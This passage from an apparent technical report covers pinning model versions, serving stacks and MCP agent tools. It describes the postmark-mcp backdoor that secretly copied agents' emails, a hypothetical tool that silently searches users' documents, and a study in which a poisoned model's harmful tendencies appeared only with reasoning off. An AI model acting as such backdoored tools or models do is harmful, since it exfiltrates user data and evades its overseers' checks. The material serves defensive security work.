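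Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. *Silent Updates* presents this as proof that providers could offer fixed, identifiable versions. The hash is an improvement on a name alone, but customers can't calculate it from the files, as npm users can, so they have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

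### Running open weights on one's own machines

Deployers can get that kind of check for a model by downloading its weights and running it themselves. They can hash the files, and nobody else can retire the model, redirect its name or put a new classifier in front of it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* suggests this for work that needs long-term stability, such as submissions to regulators, although running a model locally takes more computing power. Renting an open model from a host doesn't give the same control, as the 34 suspected changes show.

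Fixed weights alone don't fix the behaviour. A deployer that runs its own model takes over the serving stack, and has to record and preserve several other things:

- the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and the template that arranges instructions and messages into the model's input;
- the number format, since a compressed copy of the weights can give different answers;
- the software that runs the model, with all its dependencies;
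- the type of graphics processor and its drivers;
- the system prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, and any limit on reasoning.

Chauvin and colleagues had to do much of this for their own experiments. They published a lock file with the exact versions of their Python packages and a second file that sets up the other software. They also named the number format and processor model they used. npm's `package-lock.json` similarly records exact package versions, but it has no entries for processors or number formats.

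Reasoning settings need particular care. In Kaplan's experiments, a small model trained partly on harmful medical advice gave normal answers when it reasoned first, but the same weights showed harmful tendencies with reasoning switched off. A deployer that turned off reasoning to save money could change the model's behaviour more than many updates would.

Even with these settings fixed, answers can vary because of batching. Researchers have proposed software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Deployers who don't use it should expect some variation and test each case more than once.

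Self-hosting also means that the deployer doesn't automatically receive the provider's fixes. When OpenAI repaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, its customers received the fix without doing anything. A self-hosting deployer has to find and repair such faults itself. The software that runs the model will also need security updates, any of which could change the model's answers. For each update, the deployer has to either leave a known vulnerability in place or risk a change in behaviour, and only rerunning its tests will show whether behaviour has changed.

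## Can the tools an AI agent uses be pinned?

An AI agent also depends on its tools, which let the model search files, query a database or send an email. A change to any of them can change what the agent does, even if the deployer has pinned the model. Some tools are ordinary packages, which a lock file can pin, but others run on someone else's servers.

### How an agent finds and calls its tools

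Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other major providers later adopted. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools. It can run on the deployer's machine, often as a package from npm or PyPI (the Python package registry), or on a remote machine that the agent reaches over the internet.

The agent program, the software that connects the model to its tools, handles each request in four steps:

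1. It asks the server for a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts.
2. It includes this information in the text it sends to the model.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs.
4. The agent program sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server, which does the work and returns a result.

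Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that the request in step 4 doesn't identify a release of the tool. The two programs agree on a version of MCP, but that version covers only how they communicate. MCP therefore gives an agent that calls `send_email` no standard way to request last month's release of it.

| What the agent loads | What a lock file fixes | What can still change |
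|---|---|---|
| Client library | The exact version and its dependencies | The online services it contacts |
| Tool program installed in the project | The exact version and its dependencies | The online services it contacts |
| Tool program started with an instruction to fetch the latest version | Nothing | The whole program, at any start |
| Remote tool server | Nothing | Its code, its tools and their descriptions |
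| Tool description | The text, if it is part of an installed package | Any text fetched from a remote server |
| Agent program | The exact version, if it is a package in the project | The whole program, if it updates itself |

### Client libraries and the AI SDK

The AI SDK is a JavaScript library for building AI applications, made by the web hosting company Vercel. According to Vercel's *Versioning*, functions whose names begin with `experimental_` can change in any release. Vercel tells developers who use them to pin the exact version and avoid `^` and `~` ranges. Vercel also puts new features in PATCH releases, contrary to semantic versioning.

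The warning is justified. The changelog on Yarn's package site shows that PATCH release 5.0.79 moved the experimental function for connecting to MCP servers into a separate package, so developers had to edit the line that loads it. A project with the range `~5.0.78` and no lock file would have accepted that release.

### Tool programs and the postmark-mcp backdoor

A lock file protects a locally installed tool program in the same way, provided that the locked version is good. In September 2025 the security firm Koi found that `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email, was secretly copying every message to its developer's server. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the hidden BCC field. The email company Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, a fake published under its name.

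As with the malicious release of `debug`, caret and tilde ranges would have accepted 1.0.16, while a project locked to 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. A project that first installed the package after the change would have locked in the backdoor. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept running.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious release to 17 September, so the package had little time to become the trusted part of developers' daily work that Koi described. Koi's estimate that it exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is also weak, because Koi guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

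A short delay before updating might not have helped, because the public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

Many setup guides have the agent start a tool with a command such as `npx postmark-mcp@latest`, which downloads the package if necessary and runs it. Because the tool isn't installed in a project, no lock file applies, and the agent uses whichever version has the tag `latest` when it starts. Writing `npx postmark-mcp@1.0.15` pins that package, but its transitive dependencies can still change. A deployer can pin those too by installing the tool in a project with a lock file and running that copy.

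A pinned tool may still give different results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. The researchers had pinned the servers' versions, but seven tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstallation at the same versions. New transitive dependencies could explain a change after reinstallation, and a tool that looks up outside information can give different results without being reinstalled.

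Pinning a tool can also preserve a serious fault. Kim and Kang tested DBHub, which connects agents to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 carried out a request that changed data, while 0.22.6 refused it. The relevant description and schema were the same in both versions, so an agent couldn't have used them to tell which version would refuse the request.

### Remote tool servers

A deployer that connects to a remote server typically stores only the server's web address. The operator can replace the server's code at any time, and the deployer has no earlier copy to restore.

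*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. For each version of a server, the registry records a general description, packages and web addresses, but not the definitions of the server's tools. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed in at least one of the recorded items. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having changed "silently", meaning a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. For most of those servers, the wording of the general description changed, which need not affect how any tool works.

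A more worrying group of 370 servers had moved to a different host but kept the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed agent program can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Remote servers also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked servers from 1,869 code repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

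A remote service can run two releases at once while its operator installs an update. If a request didn't specify a privacy setting, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server made a new repository public, whereas 1.4 made it private. Kim and Kang ran both releases behind one address. A model that read the tool list from 1.4 could correctly omit the setting for a private repository, but if its request then reached a copy of 1.3, that copy requested a public one. Requests that included `private: true` were safe under both. Deployers can reduce this risk by having their agents specify important settings instead of relying on defaults.

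Google handled a change of tools more predictably with Antigravity, an agent it hosts that can plan work, write code and browse the web. On 17 September 2026 Google released a new version as `antigravity-preview-09-2026`, leaving the May version available under its old ID until 5 October. The built-in tools had changed considerably:

| Task | May version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `write_file(path, content)` | `write_to_file(TargetFile, CodeContent, Overwrite, Description)` |
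| Edit a file | `write_file`, which rewrites the whole file | `replace_file_content`, which replaces a range of lines |
| Read a file | `read_file(path, offset, limit)` | `view_file(AbsolutePath, StartLine, EndLine, ContentOffset)` |
| List a folder | `list_files(path)` | `list_dir(DirectoryPath)` |

Customers only had to change the ID if Google ran the tools for them and their software read only the final text. Those who ran the tools on their own machines, or whose software read the individual tool calls, had to revise their code. The separate ID kept their existing software working for only 18 days while they did this.

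### Why the wording of a description matters

A model uses a tool's description to decide whether and how to call the tool. Rewording that description is therefore closer to editing a prompt than to rewording a function's documentation in ordinary software, which doesn't affect programs that already call the function. The deployer may not know that anyone has changed the description.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested how a tool's metadata affects whether models choose it. They offered models several tools that did the same job and differed in only one respect, such as the description or the names of the inputs. The experiment covered five models and five tasks, with 50 requests per task. They rotated the order of the tools because models often favour the first one listed.

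They estimated the effect of a fuller description with a statistical model that also accounts for the tool's position in the list. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the task of creating an issue, an entry in a software project's to-do list, the estimated coefficient *β* was 1.72. This means that a tool with a description that explained its inputs was exp(1.72), or about 5.6, times as likely to be chosen as one in the same position with a brief description. Across the models and tasks, 21 of 30 estimates of *β* were clearly different from zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller description.

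The names of inputs often mattered more. When one of two email tools called the recipient `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of cases. When the input was called `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51% of cases. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an account number, while the requests gave email addresses. Adding the same explanation of the input to both tools removed the disadvantage.

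These results apply to agents that can choose between similar tools. An agent with only one email tool can't switch to another, but it can still use that tool differently after an update. Liu and colleagues tested this with 123 MCP servers and 201 tasks that required several tools. A model edited the servers' code over five rounds, adding tools, changing inputs or rewording descriptions, with instructions to preserve the original functions. A second model then scored how well agents completed the tasks, from 1 to 10.

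| Model | Original servers | After five rounds of changes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

For the three strongest models, updating a tool's description was associated with a drop of 0.81 points, almost as large as the 0.96-point drop associated with adding a tool. Removing unnecessary inputs made little difference.

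One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted a station's name or code, and the agent searched for all trains between the two cities. The revised description added that another tool could look up the code. The agent then looked up codes and searched between just two stations, so it missed the other trains and its score fell from 10 to 5. The update had also added optional price limits, but Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the new wording.

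The experiment probably overstates the harm from a typical update. The researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that passed checks on them, which gave the original versions an advantage. They also tested real releases and reported a similar drop, but there the agents did worse on the older versions, with GPT-5.4 scoring 7.56 on current servers and 6.63 on older ones. The results show that changes to tools affect agents' performance, but not that updates usually lower it.

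### Agent programs that update themselves

The agent program contains instructions for the model and code that decides which tools the model may use, so updating the program can change an agent's behaviour even if the model and tools stay the same. Updates of this kind caused the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026.

An update can even undo a model pin. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, when users who connected directly to Anthropic first ran version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, the program replaced the model name `claude-fable-5` in their personal settings with the alias `fable`, which normally selects Fable 5.1. It showed them the note "(auto-updated)" once. The program did not change the name in project settings or organisation-managed settings, so these are safer places for a pin.

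Deployers can avoid such surprises by installing a version of the program they have tested and, where possible, turning off automatic updates. With Claude Code, this also helps keep a model alias such as `opus` on the same model, because the program's version affects which model the alias selects.

But a team can't keep a program pinned indefinitely, because new models can require a newer version. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, requires Claude Code 2.1.280 or later. Once the models that the old version supports are retired, the team has to update. Until then, the program misses security fixes, and any remote tools it uses can still change.

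### Recording a hash of each tool's definition

For tools that a lock file doesn't cover, a deployer can record a hash of each tool's definition (its name, description and schema) and check it against what the server sends later. In July 2026 Vercel added two functions for this to the AI SDK, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.19*. One makes a fingerprint of each tool's description, schema and title, and the other reports differences. The developer has to store the original fingerprints and decide what the application should do when a tool's fingerprint no longer matches.

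A hash detects changes only in the fields it covers. The security scanner `mcp-scan` used to record a hash of only a tool's description. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) found that the scanner gave no warning when a tool's schema changed but its description stayed the same. The scanner's developers have since removed this hash check.

Some teams store the fingerprints in a file alongside their code, much like a lock file. A project from the database company DataStax uses one called `toolprint.lock`. If a tool's definition changes, an automatic check fails, and a developer has to investigate the change or record the new version for colleagues to review.

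Another option is to copy the definitions. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduced a program that downloads a server's definitions into the deployer's code, so the model keeps seeing the same text until someone edits it. The calls still go to the live server, though, so if its operator renames an input, the model will keep using the old name and the calls may fail. The deployer is at least likely to notice a failed call, but could easily miss a reworded description.

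### Asking for approval when a tool changes

People often approve a tool once and let the agent use it from then on. *ETDI* (2025) warns that MCP programs typically don't recheck the tool's full definition afterwards. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps the label "v1.0" but starts searching the user's documents for financial information. *ETDI* proposes signed, versioned definitions and a new approval request whenever a definition changes.

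In September 2026 Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight programs and libraries that use or scan MCP tools. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted users to approve a tool again when its schema changed to allow new inputs. VS Code, for example, links approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so they remain valid even if everything else about the tool changes.

Asking every time would produce many requests. Ameur and colleagues compared four rules using 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026:

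| When the user has to approve an existing tool again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, title or schema | 2,004 |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| The new schema may give the agent more freedom | 645 |
| The new schema rejects calls that used to work | 617 |

The last rule resembles semantic versioning because it treats only changes that break old calls as important, so it misses changes that give an agent new powers. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer, added an optional input for choosing which program interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might not be enough for another.

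Let *S* be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and *S′* the set that the new one accepts. An update is backward compatible if *S* ⊆ *S′*, since every old call remains valid. An old approval, however, remains adequate only if *S′* ⊆ *S*, so that the agent can't make any call the user hadn't already allowed. Ameur and colleagues' own rule, the third in the table, is based on this second condition, with extra checks for defaults and missing inputs.

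Ameur and colleagues' rule needs 645 approval requests, about a third of the 2,004 needed under the strictest rule, but it ignores tool descriptions. It would have accepted the new wording that led the agent to miss trains. To catch such changes, a deployer has to review descriptions too, and 807 of the 2,004 requests involved only a description or title. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 requests could lead people to approve them without reading. A team could limit the work by running its own tests after each wording change and asking a person to review it only if a test fails.

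### Versions in the MCP registry

Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry record each version of a tool's definition and publish the differences. Moving a server to a new host would count as a breaking change that users would have to approve. Agent programs could then warn about changes without each deployer keeping its own record.

This would make changes easier to see when publishers declare them honestly, but the registry would still depend on those declarations. A remote server can run different code from the version it lists, and a hash of the definition won't reveal the difference.

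### Checking what a tool does

Chen and colleagues apply behavioural fingerprinting to tools. The deployer records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, later repeats a random selection of them, and rejects the tool if the responses differ too much. In a trial where some tools had secretly changed, this reduced the number of tasks affected by bad results from 15 of 16 to nine. The checks couldn't detect two of the altered tools because none of the test inputs triggered the changed behaviour.

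`postmark-mcp` would probably have passed such a check too. Version 1.0.16 still sent each email and could still report success, and the agent couldn't see where the extra copy went. To catch the backdoor before updating, a deployer would have had to send a test email and check the recipients in its email provider's log. Koi recommended searching those logs for the hidden address, but only after the backdoor had become public.
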